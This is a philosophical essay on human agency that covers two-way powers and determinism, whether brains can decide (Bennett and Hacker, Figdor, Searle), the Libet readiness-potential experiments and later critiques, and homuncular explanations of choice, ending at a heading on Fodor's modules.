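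Clarke thought that someone could have a good reason to act but no reason to prefer one of several equally good ways of acting. Leibniz denied this, because every action is particular, so a sufficient reason to act must also be a reason to act in one particular way. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian August Crusius held, against Leibniz, that reasons are necessary for a choice but not sufficient, and that the agent must also actively embrace one of the options. The *Introduction* to the 2026 journal issue on two-way powers reports Sonja Schierbaum's argument that this view makes sense of choices between equally good options, such as a shopper's choice between two identical tins of tomatoes. Leibniz could say that the shopper took the tin nearer her hand, but he would need to find some such difference in every case.

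### One fact or two

If motives are dispositions of the agent, "her dread caused it" and "she did it" need not describe rival causes. Davidson's view that one action can have several descriptions supports this. In one of his examples, he flips a switch, turns on a light, illuminates a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler, and these are four descriptions of one action. Similarly, the woman's dread caused her refusal, and saying that she refused describes that same event.

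Steward suggests, more boldly, that the fact that someone acted is, in a sense, "the same fact" as that she wanted to do so more than she wanted any alternative. Desire is then not a further condition that must be in place before an action can happen, as a certain temperature may be for a chemical reaction. So the question of what is left for the agent to do once her desire has had its effect does not arise. But if desire is not a separate cause, we need another way to say whether the man at the gym is there to lose weight or to see his friends.

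The climber's case shows that the two descriptions are not always both true. His desire caused his grip to loosen, but letting go was not something he did, and his hands would slip whatever he thought next. The woman, by contrast, stays in control of what she is doing. If she is writing a letter of refusal and the firm telephones to offer her the same job near her parents, she can stop writing.

When a person's action goes normally, her desire's causing it and her doing it are the same event, so we don't have to choose between them. This removes the worry that her desires leave her with nothing to do. It doesn't reduce action to something simpler, though, because stopping and rewriting a letter are also things she does.

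### Acting as the exercise of a two-way power

A disposition is a kind of power, so Leibniz's answer leads naturally to theories that begin with powers. Several recent philosophers say that to act is to exercise a two-way power. They disagree about which power this is and about determinism, the view that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix everything that happens.

| Philosopher | The two-way power | Relation to determinism |
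|---|---|---|
| Kenny | An ability to act, given the opportunity | Compatible |
| Alvarez | A power to cause changes, usually by moving one's body | Leaves the question open |
| Steward | An animal's power to move itself and so settle what happens | Incompatible |
| E. J. Lowe | The will, which responds to reasons but which no earlier event activates | Incompatible |

All four can accept Locke's point that a will does not choose, even if, like Lowe, they call the will a power of choice. Medieval defenders of the will were sometimes less careful about this. Buckareff mentions William of Auvergne, who compared the will to a king and reason to a counsellor whose advice the king may ignore.

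A mother who runs into a burning house to save her children seems unable to do anything else. Alvarez argues in *Agency and Two-way Powers* that the mother does have the power to hold back, because she would stay outside if somebody told her that going in would put the children in greater danger. She only lacks a motive for holding back. Alvarez thinks that people who overlook this confuse the conditions for having an ability with the conditions for exercising it.

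Alvarez makes a similar point about compulsive hand-washers. Therapists treat them by gradually getting them used to holding back, and this treatment could not begin if they were unable to hold back at all. This is good evidence about people who can start the treatment, but weaker evidence about what a particular patient can do on her worst day.

Buckareff mainly objects that these theories do not explain why someone exercises a two-way power one way rather than the other, or why she does so when she does. Steward says that reasons influence an agent, and Lowe says that the agent was aware of them when she decided. Lowe compared critics who want more to little children who don't know when to stop asking "why?". But Davidson's man at the gym is aware of two reasons, and it is fair to ask which of them he is acting on. Saying that he has a two-way power does not answer that question. Defenders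 of these theories could add that one of his reasons causes what he does without making it inevitable, but they would then be relying on part of the causal theory.

Buckareff also argues that a basic two-way power would be a non-physical property, and that anything with such a property would be at least partly non-physical. This argument is less convincing, because Steward attributes these powers to living animals, and Buckareff would need a further argument to show that a cat that can either jump or stay put is partly immaterial. He proposes that we keep the concept of a two-way power but accept that an agent has one only because of other, more basic powers.

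### Frost's dilemma

Kim Frost questions whether a two-way power is a distinct kind of power. We usually distinguish powers by what they are powers to do, so Frost asks whether a single description covers everything that a supposed two-way power is a power to do. If one does, the power is one-way, just as being able to cry on any day of the week is not a seven-way power. If none does, the person has two one-way powers, such as a power to cry and a power to refrain from crying.

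Steward accepts that agency is a power to do one sort of thing, which is to act. She argues that it is a two-way power because an agent who has the ability and the opportunity may either exercise it or not. There are two options because one is the negation of the other, as when a woman who is able to sing either sings or does not.

This avoids the dilemma but shifts the dispute to a different question. Nearly everyone agrees that people sometimes sing and sometimes don't. Steward claims that both are possible even if everything up to that moment stays the same, which her opponents deny. Frost had suggested that "active power" would be a less misleading name for what Steward has in mind.

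Frost returned to the subject in a 2026 paper, arguing that Aristotle's two-way powers consist in systematic knowledge, such as a doctor's, and have little to do with freedom. Given what the doctor knows, the result is no accident, whether she heals or harms. Frost thinks that later theories usually fail to show how one power explains both outcomes. This is a fair criticism of anyone who says only that the woman had the power to accept or refuse, but it does not show that she lacked that power.

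Defenders of these powers also disagree about whether agents cause anything by exercising them. Pink (2019) holds that freedom is a power to determine what we do, but doubts that it is a causal power like a stone's power to break a window. He argues that a cause either determines its effect or leaves it to chance, whereas a free agent determines what she does and could equally have determined something else. According to the *Introduction*, Vanessa Carr's contribution to the 2026 issue rejects this, arguing that nothing can determine an outcome contingently. She suggests that an action determines its result without causing it, because the result is part of the action or identical with it. If someone raises her arm, her arm must go up, but nothing earlier need have made her raise it. Carr's proposal is consistent, but it doesn't explain why she raised her arm, because the necessity holds only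 between raising an arm and the arm's rising.

### What powers leave open about determinism

Groff, in *Sublating the Free Will Problematic*, describes a view on which laws of nature hold because things of certain kinds have powers to produce certain changes. On this view, outcomes are brought about by the things that have the powers, not by the laws. If agents bring things about by their own powers, it may then seem that no law could make the woman refuse the job.

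This corrects the view that laws of nature make people act, but it does not refute determinism. Fire melts wax by its own power, but this power is one-way, meaning that fire has to melt the wax when conditions are right. If all our powers were one-way, earlier conditions would fix everything we did, although we would still be the ones who did it.

*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) sets out a well-known argument that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, the woman could have accepted the job only if she were free to act in a way inconsistent with the actual past or the actual laws. Most people think both are fixed. We can restate the argument for someone who believes in powers by replacing the laws with the powers things have, so saying that agents bear powers does not answer it.

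Compatibilists, who think that determinism leaves room for free will, can also say that the woman could have accepted the offer. Kenny holds that the relevant kind of possibility is having both the ability and the opportunity. She knew how to accept an offer, the firm was waiting for her answer, and her telephone worked. Determinism would imply that she was never going to accept, but it would not take away her ability or her opportunity to do so.

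Steward also thinks an agent must be able to act or not act with the whole past held fixed, which no one could do if determinism were true. So she and Kenny can agree that the woman has powers but disagree about which power she needs. In her *Response to Kim Frost* (2013), Steward acknowledged that compatibilism can take "far more sophisticated forms" than the one she had mainly opposed.

Her strongest reason for requiring the open alternative is that without it there would be no agents. If earlier causes had already settled what the woman would do, she would have nothing left to settle. But water dissolves salt even when it can't do anything else, so a thing can do something even if the outcome was inevitable. Determinism would therefore not show that nobody acts, though it might show that nobody chooses, if choosing requires that nothing has settled the matter beforehand. Compatibilists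 dispute that requirement.

Andrew Latham's book *Indirect Freedom* offers a way to avoid taking sides. According to Bauer's summary in *Hot Off The Press* (2026), Latham argues that our concept of free will is conditional. If people have powers of the kind Steward describes, free will requires them, but if nobody has them, it does not. This would explain why people feel able to hold one another responsible before physicists settle whether determinism is true. It would not satisfy Steward, who thinks that if nobody had such powers, there would be no agents to hold responsible.

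## Whether a brain can decide

A brain is an organ, not a power, so saying that the woman's brain turned down the job avoids the mistake Locke complained of. Brains use oxygen, send signals down the spinal cord and form new connections, so we have to ask whether they also decide. Everyone in this dispute agrees that the woman needed her brain to decide.

### From Wittgenstein's remark to an argument about brains

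In section 281 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a critic asking whether he means that there is no pain without pain behaviour. He replies that we can say that something has sensations, sees, hears or is conscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like)" one. Hacker and the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett extended this remark to thinking, knowing and deciding in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). George Henry Lewes had made a similar point in 1877, in a line that Hacker quotes in his chapter *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024): "It is the man and not the brain that thinks".

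Applied to deciding, the argument runs as follows:

1. Part of knowing what "decide" means is knowing how people behave when they decide. They compare alternatives, ask for advice, announce a choice, and then carry it out or explain why they have changed their minds.
2. So it makes sense to say that something decided only if it makes sense to describe it as behaving in such ways.
3. It makes no sense to describe a brain as behaving in such ways.
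4. So "her brain decided" makes no sense, and neither does "her brain did not decide".
5. No experiment could therefore show that brains decide.

Bennett and Hacker call the behaviour in the first premise a criterion and distinguish it from evidence that we learn from experience. Dark clouds are evidence of rain only because people have seen rain follow them. Similarly, a neuroscientist can discover that a pattern of brain activity accompanies deciding only if she can already tell in some other way when people decide.

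The second premise does not require anyone to show what they have decided. In his chapter, Hacker considers a patient completely paralysed by a drug before surgery. The patient may be in pain and unable to groan, but we know what it would be for the patient to groan. Similarly, the woman could make up her mind while lying silently in the dark. Bennett and Hacker (2006) argue in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* that a brain is different. A little girl who thinks the cat is under the sofa can toddle over to look for it, and can look puzzled if it isn't there, but her brain can't do either.

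The fourth step is the most ambitious, because a false statement normally has a true denial. "Her brain weighs ten pounds" is false, and weighing it would show that. In a foreword to Bennett and Hacker's book, the physiologist Denis Noble suggests testing a new way of speaking by stating the opposite and asking whether any conceivable experiment could decide between the two. "Her brain decided" fails this test if every scan and every action would be the same whether or not we said it. But it could fail because it is just another way of saying that she decided, which would make it unhelpful but not nonsense.

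### What sort of mistake it would be

Bennett and Hacker named the supposed mistake the mereological fallacy, from the Greek word for a part. Kenny had criticised much the same thing in 1971 as the homunculus fallacy. Some critics object that no fallacy is involved. In *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, Smit and Hacker (2014) agree that, strictly speaking, a fallacy is an invalid argument, while this mistake is applying a predicate to the wrong thing. They call it a fallacy loosely because it leads people into invalid arguments. This is reasonable, since "her brain decided, so she didn't" is an argument, and a bad one if brains cannot decide.

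Bennett and Hacker accept that some psychological verbs apply to parts of a person, since a leg may hurt and a head may itch. They also say their point doesn't depend on the mind being more than a mechanism. A clock is wholly mechanical, but it is the whole clock that keeps time rather than the cone-shaped pulley inside it, just as it is the whole aeroplane that flies rather than its engines.

These comparisons show that some activities belong to wholes, but they don't show that it would be nonsense to attribute them to parts. A jet engine can't fly by itself, but that seems to be a fact about jet engines. A firework rocket is little more than an engine with a stick attached, and it flies. If deciding is like flying, we would have to investigate whether a brain can do it.

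### Searle on criteria and facts

The American philosopher John Searle replied to Bennett and Hacker in *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (Bennett, Hacker and colleagues, 2007). He accepted that we learn words such as "pain" by connecting them with behaviour, but denied that we can learn from this what pain is or what can have it. He accused them of "confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology", meaning with what exists (quoted in Humphries, *Do Brains Think?*).

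Bennett and Hacker answered that they had never identified pain with groaning. Humphries thinks this refutes the charge of behaviourism, and gives the example of someone who recites the alphabet silently. He is right about that charge, but Searle's objection also raises a question about the second premise. Even if people learn the word "decide" from what whole people do, we can still ask why only something that behaves like a whole person can decide.

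Suppose surgeons could keep a patient's brain alive after the rest of her body died, and connect it to a microphone and a loudspeaker. The brain answers questions about her childhood, asks for advice about her house, and says it has decided to sell. Most people would think somebody had decided. Bennett and Hacker could say that the patient had decided, because she had survived in a much reduced form, or that the brain and its equipment together now behaved like a person. Either way, a brain without arms, legs or a face would be doing something very like deciding.

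This would not show that brains decide inside ordinary heads. If a house's porch had never been built, the rest would still be a house, but a house with a porch is not two houses. In a discussion under Figdor's *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, Luke Roelofs raised the similar possibility that something cannot have a psychological predicate if it is part of a larger system that has it. If deciding follows this rule, the brain could decide on the surgeons' bench but not in the woman's head, because there she does the deciding.

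Such a rule would explain why "her brain decided" sounds wrong but can still be understood. It would need some support, though, because some verbs apply to both a person and a part of her, as when a woman and her hand both bleed. One reason to apply the rule to deciding is that a decision commits whoever makes it. The woman has to write to the firm and can apologise for the delay, and it is hard to see what her brain would also owe anyone.

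### Whether the brain is part of the person

Searle also objected that the fallacy isn't about parts and wholes, because a brain is part of a person's body and not part of the person. Bennett and Hacker replied that a brain is part of a human being, as a dog's brain is part of a dog. They thought "part of a person" sounds odd because "person" indicates a status, which includes having duties and rights. They compared the United Kingdom, which was a member of the European Union when they wrote in 2006, although London, one of its parts, was not. Similarly, Jack can be a person and have a brain as one of his parts, although the brain is not a person.

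Van Buuren, in *The philosophical–anthropological foundations of Bennett and Hacker’s critique of neuroscience*, agrees that deciding belongs to the human being as a whole but denies that the brain is literally a part of the human being. If the brain is not part of a woman, ascribing her decision to it still ascribes the decision to something other than her, so the main claim does not depend on the theory of parts. Humphries reaches a similar conclusion from P. F. Strawson's view that a person is a single thing with both physical and mental characteristics, so that the same woman can be both thin and happy.

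The objection would matter more if the woman were her brain, because then "her brain decided" and "she decided" would both be true. Bennett and Hacker attribute such a view to Searle, who described human beings as embodied brains. They reply that he would then be about seven inches tall and weigh three pounds. He could answer that people say "I am six feet tall" because their bodies are, just as a driver may say "I'm parked outside" when the car is. But then he would have to treat a great many ordinary statements about people as statements about something they own.

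### Where deciding takes place

Searle compared consciousness with digestion, which takes place in the stomach, and saw nothing puzzling in the claim that conscious states occur in the brain. Bennett and Hacker answered that a surgeon can open a stomach and see it digesting food, but on opening a skull sees only what happens in the brain while the patient thinks. If we ask where a woman decided to get married, the answer might be "on the train", but never "in the prefrontal lobes, of course". They also pointed out that we can ask where the crack in a steel girder is, but not where the girder's strength is.

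This argument is less convincing than their others. Strength is a standing property, while deciding is an event, and we can often locate events more or less precisely. People who ask where a couple got engaged want the name of a restaurant, but another question may call for a more precise answer. Still, knowing exactly where a decision took place would not tell us who made it. A goalkeeper makes a save even though it takes place at her fingertips.

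### Figdor's literalism

Carrie Figdor starts instead from how scientists use these words. Biologists write that bacteria communicate, that plants choose and that neurons predict. In her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor defends Literalism, the view that such statements are best read literally, as attributing the same capacities that people have. In *Cognition beyond the human domain* (2020), García Rodríguez sets out the alternatives Figdor considers.

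| View of "the neurons decided" | Does it make sense? | Is it literal? | Is it the same capacity as in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | No | – | – |
| Metaphor | Yes | No | – |
| Technical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Literalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bennett and Hacker hold the first view. Daniel Dennett's claim that parts of the brain "sort of" decide is a version of the third. Literalism is a view about meaning, so every statement of this kind could still be false. But if Figdor is right, "her brain decided" could at least be true.

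Figdor compares psychological words with "gold". People once recognised gold by its colour and weight, and then chemists discovered its atomic number and used it to correct them. She thinks that mathematical models are now doing the same for "decide". Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which describes a choice between two options as a running total of evidence, *x*. In each short interval Δ*t*, the total changes as follows:

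change in *x* = *v* × Δ*t* + random noise

Here *v* is large when the evidence is clear and small when it is poor. The process ends when *x* reaches an upper boundary for one option or a lower boundary for the other. Choices are slower but more accurate when the boundaries are far apart. The model fits people's choices and reaction times, and researchers have also fitted it to those of fruit flies, including flies with a mutation that changed how fast and accurately they responded. Figdor argues that if the model describes deciding in people, it also describes deciding in flies.

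García Rodríguez objects that Figdor assumes what she needs to prove. The study of flies tested whether a mutation affected their decision-making, and Figdor herself writes that it did not aim to show that flies make decisions. If we already accept that an animal decides, the model can help us understand the steps involved, but a good fit does not show that the thing being modeled decides. The objection is a good one, because equations apply to any quantities that behave in the right way. Physicists used the mathematics of diffusion to describe drifting particles long before psychologists used it to describe choices.

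Even if the argument succeeded, it would not show that a brain decides. The model fits the behavior of flies, which are whole animals. Figdor's main example involving neurons uses a different model, of learning and anticipation. Smortchkova, in *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book, mentions a 2009 paper by Kiani and Shadlen called "Representation of confidence associated with a decision by neurons in the parietal cortex". In that experiment, monkeys judged which way some dots were moving, and the neurons represented how confident the monkeys were, though the title can easily be misread as describing a decision by neurons.

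### Whether the rules have changed

*The Nonsense View*, Figdor's book chapter on Bennett and Hacker, argues that their criticism fails by their own standards. According to García Rodríguez, Figdor reasons that the rules for using psychological words have changed because they now depend partly on evidence from models. Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to introduce new concepts. They describe how we could adopt a secondary use of "conscious" by calling a brain conscious whenever its owner is, but they think this use would explain nothing.

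The disagreement is partly about whether the rules for using the word "decide" have already changed. Many neuroscientists define a decision as a provisional commitment to a plan or belief after weighing evidence. If "commitment" only means that activity in a circuit has reached a threshold, then a circuit can decide, and we can measure when it does. This is a good technical use, but results about circuits that decide in this sense do not automatically apply to people who decide in the ordinary sense.

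Figdor rejects the technical reading. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she argues that every reason offered so far for distinguishing the two senses already assumes that the human case is the real one. The Notre Dame review of *Pieces of Mind* points out that she omits the possibility that a capacity in another species may differ from ours without being a lesser version of it. For example, bats and some people can both find their way by echoes, but in different ways.

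García Rodríguez suggests that mental capacities may have no common core, and that things could count as having them by having some of the features on an open list. On his account of Figdor's evidence, neurons behave flexibly and fit the models, but they lack conscious feeling and the links to beliefs, desires and intentions that human decisions have. This seems a sensible way to describe borderline cases. It also makes the choice of word less important, because anyone asking whether a brain could be answerable for a refusal has to look at the features it lacks.

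Figdor also argues that a part can sometimes do what its whole does. A rotating thing can have rotating parts, and she expects her critics to reply, "OK for rotating, but surely not for deciding!" Bennett and Hacker need a reason for treating deciding differently. They cannot appeal to a general rule about parts, since they agree that legs hurt. Their reason has to come from what deciding involves, such as acting on the decision and being able to explain it. A brain contributes to all of these, but that does not show that the brain does them.

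### Libet's experiment

Neuroscientists have claimed that the brain decides before the person does. The claim goes back to an experiment that Benjamin Libet and colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. They flicked their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, without planning when, and then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity, and electrodes on the arm recorded when the muscles became active.

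The recordings showed a readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that two German researchers had described in the 1960s. It is too faint to see reliably in a single trial, so Libet's team averaged the recordings from about forty trials, lined up by the moment the muscles became active.

| Event | Average time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, if the participant had planned ahead | About 1,000 milliseconds |
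| Readiness potential begins, if not | About 550 milliseconds |
| Participant reports first wanting to move | About 200 milliseconds |

In a separate test, participants timed a touch on the skin about 50 milliseconds too early, so Libet thought the awareness of wanting to move might come about 150 milliseconds before the muscles became active. In either case, the readiness potential started at least a third of a second before the awareness. Libet and colleagues wrote that the brain "decides" to start the movement, or at least to prepare it, before the person is aware of any decision. They put the verb in quotation marks, which later accounts often leave out. Libet also believed people could still veto the movement in the remaining time.

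### A ramp made out of noise

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene proposed that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect a decision at all. They used a relative of the drift-diffusion model, in which activity builds up but also leaks away:

change in *x* = (*I* − *k* × *x*) × Δ*t* + random noise

*I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate of leakage. The push alone is too weak to bring *x* to the threshold for moving, so *x* hovers below the threshold until random fluctuations carry it over.

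In Schurger's model, the slow build-up comes from the averaging. Suppose a harbour master measures the water level in the seconds before each wave that spills over a wall, and averages the measurements. The average will rise towards the moment of spilling, because she has selected only the occasions when the water got that high. The rise doesn't show that a spill was already settled when the average began to climb. In the model, the threshold is crossed only shortly before the movement, close to when people report wanting to move.

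The team also predicted that, if activity is always drifting, people would respond fastest when it already happened to be near the threshold. To test this, they interrupted participants with clicks at random moments and asked them to press a button as soon as they heard one. A build-up like the readiness potential preceded the fastest responses but not the slowest, even though participants could not have known when a click was coming.

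### Later findings

Later experiments have weakened the original interpretation. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep just after participants pressed a button. When the beep came later, participants reported a later time for their decision to press. So their reports depended partly on something that happened after the movement, and can't simply have recorded when an intention appeared.

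Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) trained a computer to detect readiness potentials as they developed and turn on a stop light when it detected one. Participants could still cancel their movements if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun. So for most of its course, the readiness potential did not guarantee that they would move.

Uri Maoz and colleagues (2019) compared choices that mattered with arbitrary ones. Participants chose between two charities, knowing either that their choice would affect which one got the money or that both would get the same amount. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent, or nearly absent, before the ones that mattered. So even if the readiness potential reflects a decision to flick a wrist, we cannot assume that a similar signal came before the woman's refusal of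 the job.

In 2011 Itzhak Fried and colleagues published evidence that did not rely on averages. They recorded single neurons in patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Using about 250 neurons, they could predict an approaching movement with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported deciding. This is better evidence of early preparation than Libet had. But Jake Gavenas and colleagues (2024), who include Schurger and Maoz, showed that a simulated network of neurons can produce such gradual increases in firing from its own random fluctuations. The simulation predicted that neurons which increase their firing together would be correlated beforehand, and recordings from patients confirmed this. If the increases in patients arise this way, they can help predict when a movement will happen without already having determined that it will.

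### What depends on the wording

Brain activity changes before people report wanting to move, and Schultze-Kraft found how late people can still stop. Neither finding depends on how we use "decide". Bennett and Hacker list research on voluntary movement among their examples of work that a misguided question can make futile. That seems too harsh here, because Libet's question, however he worded it, led to others that experiments could answer.

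The claim that the brain decides before the person does goes well beyond the measurements. It assumes that the readiness potential is a decision, that the person decides only when she becomes aware of wanting to move, and that she and her brain are separate deciders, either of which can decide first. Schurger's model gives reason to doubt the first assumption. The second is doubtful because people sometimes notice only afterwards that they have made up their minds. Participants had also already agreed to take part and to move at some point, so they had only to choose when.

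The third assumption depends on the wording, and it fails even if Literalism is true. If her brain's deciding is part of how she decides, her brain can't decide before she does, just as a runner's legs can't finish a race before the runner. If brains can't decide, only the woman could have decided. Tom James, a neuroscientist, also rejects the idea of a rival decider in the brain, in Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*. He argues that the brain produces behaviour that we can accurately describe as deciding, without containing a process that does the deciding. He also holds that decisions cannot cause actions, because he counts them as non-physical. But that conclusion needs a separate argument, because if the woman is the one who decides, we would expect to find no decider in her brain.

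Suppose researchers found that activity in her brain on Monday had fixed what she would tell the firm on Friday, and that nothing she learned or thought about in between could have made any difference. She would have good reason to be disturbed, and being told that, strictly speaking, brains do not decide would not comfort her.

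## Explaining a choice by parts that do not choose

If there is no decider in the woman's brain, a theory of how she decides has to describe parts that do something simpler than deciding. This is harder than it sounds, because the easiest words for describing those parts are words for what people do.

### The inner chooser

Kenny argues that we cannot explain how we recognise a friend by saying that we compare the person in front of us with a mental picture of her. If the picture were a photograph in an album, we would have to recognise it as a photograph of her, so we would still need to explain recognition. Kenny thinks the theory seems to explain something only because the idea of a mental picture is so vague.

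In *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, Balderas Rosas (2014) separates several faults that philosophers have called the homunculus fallacy. One is to describe something in human terms when it is not enough like a human being, which is close to what Bennett and Hacker call the mereological fallacy. Another is to give an empty explanation, like Descartes's account of seeing. A theory can have one fault without the other. A textbook that says the eye "tells" the brain about light uses a human word for an organ, but still explains something if it goes on to describe the signals. A theory that puts a real miniature person behind the eyes can properly describe him in human terms, but does not explain how we see.

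For choices, the empty explanation leads to a regress:

1. Whenever something chooses, it does so because something inside it chooses.
2. The woman chose to refuse the job.
3. So something inside her chose to refuse it.
4. So something inside that also chose, and so on without end.

Anyone who stops the series by saying that people need inner choosers but inner choosers do not would have to explain why the woman, unlike her inner chooser, can't choose without one.

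### Dividing the work

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in the 1970s to replace the little man with a team, none of whose members can do what the whole team does. Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes his original description. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides it into "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". These are homunculi, since their tasks sound like things people do. The programmer then divides each of them into less clever homunculi, and keeps dividing until those left only add, subtract or pick the larger of two numbers, which a simple machine can do.

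The philosopher William Lycan, who named this approach homuncular functionalism, illustrated it with the ability to recognise faces. Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, sets out the steps:

1. A person recognises a face and says whose it is.
2. A viewpoint locator works out whether the view is from the left, the right or the front. An analyser turns the features into a code, and a librarian looks for a match in memory. A public relations officer then has the name spoken aloud.
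3. The analyser consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which gives each square a 0 or a 1.
4. The scanner consists of a light meter and a device that reports 0 or 1 depending on how dark the square is.
5. The light meter works by means of chemicals that react to light.

Lycan made up the details, but they show how the regress can end, because nothing in the last two steps recognises anybody. On this approach, the first premise of the regress is false, since something can choose, or recognise a face, without containing anything else that does so.

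The example also shows how much work can remain after a few steps, since the librarian still has a demanding job. Lycan's process also starts only when the input is a face, so something has to tell faces from clocks and hats. That is easier than telling whose face it is, but somebody would have to divide that job too. Until someone has done this for every job on the list, the explanation partly depends on work that nobody has done yet.

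### Whether parts may share a power with the whole

Homuncular functionalists require that the parts have different and simpler powers than the whole, and that the division continue until no part needs intelligence. Figdor argues in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy* that these requirements are unnecessary. A machine may lift boxes because a camshaft in its engine lifts valve covers, and a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules do. Nobody considers these explanations empty just because they use the same verb for the whole and its parts.

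A good explanation of a choice can cite other choices. A hiring panel may choose a candidate because three of its five members chose her, and this explains the panel's choice well. But it would not help someone who wanted to know what choosing is or how anything can choose.

Figdor answers that we can learn what deciding is from mathematical models, so it would not matter whether parts decide too. But then the explanation would come from the equations, and the drift-diffusion model's equation does not include a smaller decider. So even on Figdor's view, the presence of deciders among the woman's parts would not explain her ability to decide.

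### Jobs and the things that do them

Johnson has a different objection to Lycan, who treats the librarian and the analyser as things at a level between the person and her cells, as though the person consisted of them and they consisted of cells. Atoms, molecules and a cell are different things, and the larger ones consist of the smaller, but a segment of DNA, a gene and a carrier of hereditary information are one thing under three descriptions. Johnson thinks that psychological capacities are related to neural activity in the second way. If so, going from the librarian to the neurons identifies what does the librarian's job, as anatomists did when they found that the heart pumps blood, rather than dividing the librarian any further.

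"The librarian" might then describe the woman's ability to compare a face with faces she remembers, and the cells that make this possible would be the ability's vehicle. Neither the ability nor the cells need be an agent that makes the comparison for her. Anatomists would have to find out whether one group of cells does the whole job, since an ability may depend on a separate part, as a camera's light metering does, or on no separate part, as a bicycle's balance does.

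### Where the dividing stops

Dennett originally thought the division into simpler parts could stop at neurons, which he treated as simple functionaries. He later decided that he had stopped at least one step too early. He now thought that neurons compete for energy and raw materials, and that the successful ones gain more influence in their networks. He also regretted using the word "committee", because it suggested an orderly office.

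*The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science* (Gessell and De Brigard, 2018) describes evidence that neurons are more than simple on-off switches. Neurons can exchange signals through direct links called gap junctions and release chemicals that affect whole circuits instead of a single neighbour. By 2017 Dennett had moved the mindless level inside the neuron, to parts such as the proteins that carry materials around the cell.

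Gessell and De Brigard think Dennett's description of neurons as having wants creates a problem. A psychologist who divides a person's abilities into parts expects to reach simpler and simpler tasks, but a biologist who works upwards from proteins would reach neurons with wants. The two may therefore not arrive at the same components, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to match every component in a psychologist's theory with a group of cells.

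Describing neurons as competing for energy does not bring back the regress, however. The regress arises only if the explanation uses the power it is meant to explain, and a neuron can compete for energy without considering a job in another city. Dennett did not think neurons were conscious in any rich sense either, and wrote that if they were, "then so is athlete's foot".

### People and their machinery

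Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969) distinguishes two levels of explanation, which helps to keep people separate from their parts. Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000) quotes and defends the distinction. At the personal level, we explain what people do by "the needs, desires, intentions and beliefs of an actor in an environment". At the subpersonal level, we describe brains and events in the nervous system. If a man snatches his hand from a stove, the personal explanation is that it hurt. To learn more about how the pain made him move, we have to switch to the subpersonal level and ask about his nerves.

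Hornsby argues that this distinction is more than the difference between a whole and its parts. A gas has a pressure and a temperature, and its molecules have speeds, but neither is a person. Physicists can also explain the gas's behaviour by describing its molecules, and she thinks nothing similar is possible for people. When you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, we understand what you did by seeing that it made sense, which a description of your nerve cells would not show us. She also thinks that Dennett later abandoned his own distinction.

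Hornsby is right that events in cells do not show whether a reason was a good one. But we can use the team of homunculi to explain how anyone is able to weigh a salary against a long journey home. Someone who understands a car's engine can explain how the car is able to climb a hill, but not why the driver went up it. In the same way, we can explain the woman's ability to choose, and some of her mistakes, in terms of simpler parts, but we still have to ask her what she had against the job.

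### Parts that "sort of" believe

Bennett and Hacker objected to the idea of evaluators and rememberers inside the brain. Dennett (2007) replied to them in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*. According to Bennett and Hacker, he agreed that it would be wrong to attribute fully fledged beliefs to parts of the brain. But he thought that part of a brain could "sort of believe" that there is an open door a few feet ahead, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. He considered it a discovery of neuroscience that parts of our brains do things very like guessing and deciding.

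Bennett and Hacker answered that the child meets some of the usual criteria for believing her father is a doctor, since she says he is one and points to his office when somebody asks where the doctor is. A piece of brain, they said, meets none of these criteria. They added that, by the same reasoning, brains are sort of oceans because they have waves. They also asked whether a part that sort of believes something has a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

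Comparing what cells do to believing is supposed to help explain it. We can test how much the comparison helps by leaving it out. Suppose a group of cells becomes active when there is a gap in front of a man who is walking, and steers him towards it. If the cells respond to a door painted on a wall, they have failed to perform their function, and he will walk into the wall. This description allows for error without mentioning beliefs, and allowing for error is probably the main attraction of talking about beliefs. A smoke alarm can also go off in error when someone burns toast, but nobody thinks the alarm has been deceived.

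So Dennett's explanation needs parts with functions they can fail to perform, but not parts with attitudes, even reduced ones. Dennett could say that having such a function is all he meant by "sort of believing". The disagreement would then be mostly about words, since Bennett and Hacker do not deny that parts of the brain have functions. The words can still mislead. If a part of the brain really believed that the door was open, we could ask what its evidence was and whether it should have been more careful, but it makes sense to ask these questions only of the man, not of his cells.

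Figdor objects that no evidence could show Dennett to be wrong. If scientists find that a group of neurons has a memory, Dennett can always reply that it has only what he called a "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" version of one. The objection is fair against anyone who insists that parts can only have lesser versions of what people have. But an explanation in terms of functions does not depend on that claim. It only has to work without assuming that the parts believe or choose anything.

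### Fodor's modules

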